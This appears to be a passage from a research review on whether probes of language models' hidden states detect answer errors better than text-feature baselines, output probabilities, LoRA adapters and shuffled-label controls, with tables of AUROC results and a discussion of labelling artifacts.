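Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked small models to write the conclusions of logic problems and trained probes to predict whether the conclusions were correct. They compared the probes with a classifier that used ten simple features of the written answer, covering its length, format and completeness. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the AUROCs were:

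| Standard for a correct answer | Ten text features | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Lenient | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Combining the two didn't help. The models usually failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so a reader could spot the failure without understanding the logic. Before the model began its answer, four features of the problem's difficulty also predicted success better than any of the probes. A hidden-state verifier easily beat Li and Zhu's text encoder, but that encoder was weak, and a weak baseline can make hidden states look better than they are.

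The hidden states may still have contained information about correctness. The probes may have failed to extract it, or the visible signs may have been so clear that nothing else could improve the prediction. Villuri and colleagues therefore gave the model the premises and a proposed conclusion, and had it answer only "YES" or "NO" instead of writing its own conclusion. Half of the 1,200 proposed conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not".

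Qwen3 0.6B answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states still separated valid from invalid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.964 on kinds of problem the probe was not trained on.

Part of the signal came from the proposed conclusion alone. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 for a matched probe with the premises. The probe without premises scored 0.933 on edits that added "not", which often makes a sentence sound unlikely. On edits that only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the probe without premises scored 0.592, while the probe with premises scored 0.915. The role swaps are therefore better evidence that the model compares the conclusion with the premises.

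A second task removed this clue completely. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves. After 3 steps left and 2 up, for example, it stands at (−3, 2). The model judges whether a proposed final position is correct. Each wrong position was the correct endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so right and wrong positions were equally common overall. A probe that received only the position scored 0.500, the expected chance level.

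| Input to the score | Paths of 2 or 3 moves | Paths of 4 to 6 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed position only | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model's preference for "YES" over "NO" | 0.587 | 0.538 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.704 | 0.581 |

On short paths, the hidden states therefore contain some information about how the position relates to the moves. The model need not have computed the exact endpoint, because knowing that most moves go left is enough to reject many positions on the right. On longer paths the probe finds little, which shows that it doesn't produce a high score on every task.

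Villuri and colleagues also tested a baseline that most probing experiments omit: the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO". On the logic task, this difference was always above zero for Qwen3 0.6B, so the model always said "YES". But the difference was higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887, and moving the threshold to a value chosen on other problems raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference had an AUROC of 0.979 and the probe 0.989. Most of what the probe found was therefore already available from the model's output probabilities, without access to the hidden states.

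The researchers supplied the proposed conclusions, so this is mainly a test of checking statements. The 82 cases that the 4-billion-parameter model judged wrongly come closest to testing whether a probe can detect a model's own mistakes. A probe trained on other problems judged 63.4% of them correctly, a real but modest advantage over the model's own judgement.

### Labels that create a false signal

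Suppose a program marks an answer correct when it contains enough words from the reference answer. Longer answers will pass more often, whether or not they are right. Hidden states contain information about an answer's length and wording, so a probe can predict the program's marks without detecting any errors. Testing on new problems won't expose this, because the same program labels them too.

In the writing experiment by Villuri and colleagues, the probe scored 0.856 in a transfer test with keyword-based labels, and the ten text features scored 0.870. The researchers then had two language models grade the answers independently, and the two agreed in at least 99% of cases. This regrading lowered the share of strictly correct answers from 15.7% to 5.5%, so at least about two thirds of the answers that the keyword method had accepted were wrong. It also changed which inputs best predicted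 success.

The looped-model study found two faults in its own earlier GSM8K test:

- **The length limit.** Ouro had 224 tokens in which to answer, and 60.6% of its answers to a new set of problems counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the program could read were correct. Many of the original "errors" were unfinished solutions, so a probe could predict them by recognising a long solution.
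- **The cut-off point.** To avoid showing the probe the answer, the test cut each solution just before the correct number first appeared. A solution that never reached that number ran on until its final-answer line, so the length of the text depended on the label.

Small changes in labelling can also alter a comparison between detectors. In the first logic experiment, Ouro sometimes gave more than one final answer. Labelling responses by the first of these instead of the last changed 77 of 1,745 labels, about 4%. The score of a text classifier made by fine-tuning DeBERTa, an older language model, dropped from 0.770 to 0.523, while the hidden-state probe's rose from 0.758 to 0.777. With last-answer labels, the text appeared to explain everything the probe found, and with first-answer labels it appeared to explain almost nothing. Neither conclusion is safe, because the relabelled test had only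 29 wrong answers. On the larger second dataset, which used first answers throughout, DeBERTa and the probe again scored about the same.

Seo and colleagues criticise SelfAware, a test of whether models recognise what they don't know, because it labels questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for every model. Even if these labels are accurate, a detector can learn them from the wording of the question, so its success isn't evidence of what a particular model knows.

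### Why LoRA sharpens the problem

LoRA changes the hidden states, so it can add a feature that the frozen states lack. Suppose that, in the labelled data, a model usually gets questions about minor treaties wrong. A linear probe can use this pattern only if the frozen states already distinguish such questions along a single direction. LoRA can train the earlier layers to detect these questions and pass the result to the classifier.

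After training, the adapted model will have a clear internal signal for "probably wrong", but that signal came from the labels. LoRA's lead over a probe therefore doesn't show that the original model already had an error signal that the probe missed. This may not matter to someone who only wants a good detector, unless the subjects of the questions change, because a pattern learned from the labels may then no longer hold.

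The closest evidence comes from *Probing via Prompting*, which trained a prefix rather than a LoRA. Both change hidden states inside the model. On the trained GPT-2, the prefix learned random labels far better than the linear probe did, but it hardly learned them at all when GPT-2's weights were reset to random values. Li and colleagues suggest that a component inside the layers can build on what a trained model already computes, while random weights only hinder it. If LoRA behaves similarly, testing it on a reset model would greatly understate its ability to learn arbitrary labels, so the random-label test has to use the trained model.

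Kapoor and colleagues came close to such a control with the LoRA detector that they trained on wrong answers with the original labels.

Another control is a "twin" adapter trained on scrambled labels, similar to İşcan's placebo. The looped-model study used one, though not for detecting errors. It trained a LoRA to associate adding a fixed vector to the hidden states with correct answers and subtracting it with wrong ones. In the twin, the pairing was random. On 90 test questions, adding the vector raised the success rate by 0.8 percentage points with the real adapter and lowered it by 1.1 with the twin, a difference well within chance. The real adapter also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 9.4 points, and the twin lowered it by 7.2. The twin's similar loss suggests that the real adapter's loss did not come from what it had learned about correctness.

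An error detector could be compared with a twin whose training labels are shuffled among answers to the same question. If a model got a question right in three of four attempts, the twin would be trained on three "right" labels and one "wrong" label, assigned to the four attempts at random. It could still learn how hard the question is, but not how to recognise the failed attempt. The difference in performance between the two would measure what the real detector had learned about individual answers.

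A control excludes an explanation only when the detector clearly beats it, and each one leaves others open:

| Control | Explanation it excludes | What could still produce a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels tied to a word, topic or position | The adapter memorised labels for things that recur | Question difficulty, or signs in the text |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | The probe recognises where in the text a state comes from | Question difficulty |
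| A classifier that sees only the question | The detector recognises hard subjects or question types | Signs in the answer, or familiarity that a small classifier misses |
| Two answers to the same question | The detector recognises hard questions | Length, hedging or the timing of the answer |
| A strong classifier given the same text | The error is visible in the writing | Facts that the classifier doesn't know |
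| Wrong answers taken from other questions' correct answers | Wrong answers look unlikely by themselves | Partial checking against the question |
| The model's own scores for "yes" and "no" | The output probabilities already contain the verdict | Anything in the question or text that those scores miss |
| Exact labels, or a second method of grading | The detector predicts the grading method's mistakes | Question difficulty, or signs in the text |
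| A LoRA twin with labels shuffled within each question | The gain comes from extra training or question difficulty | Visible differences between the answers |
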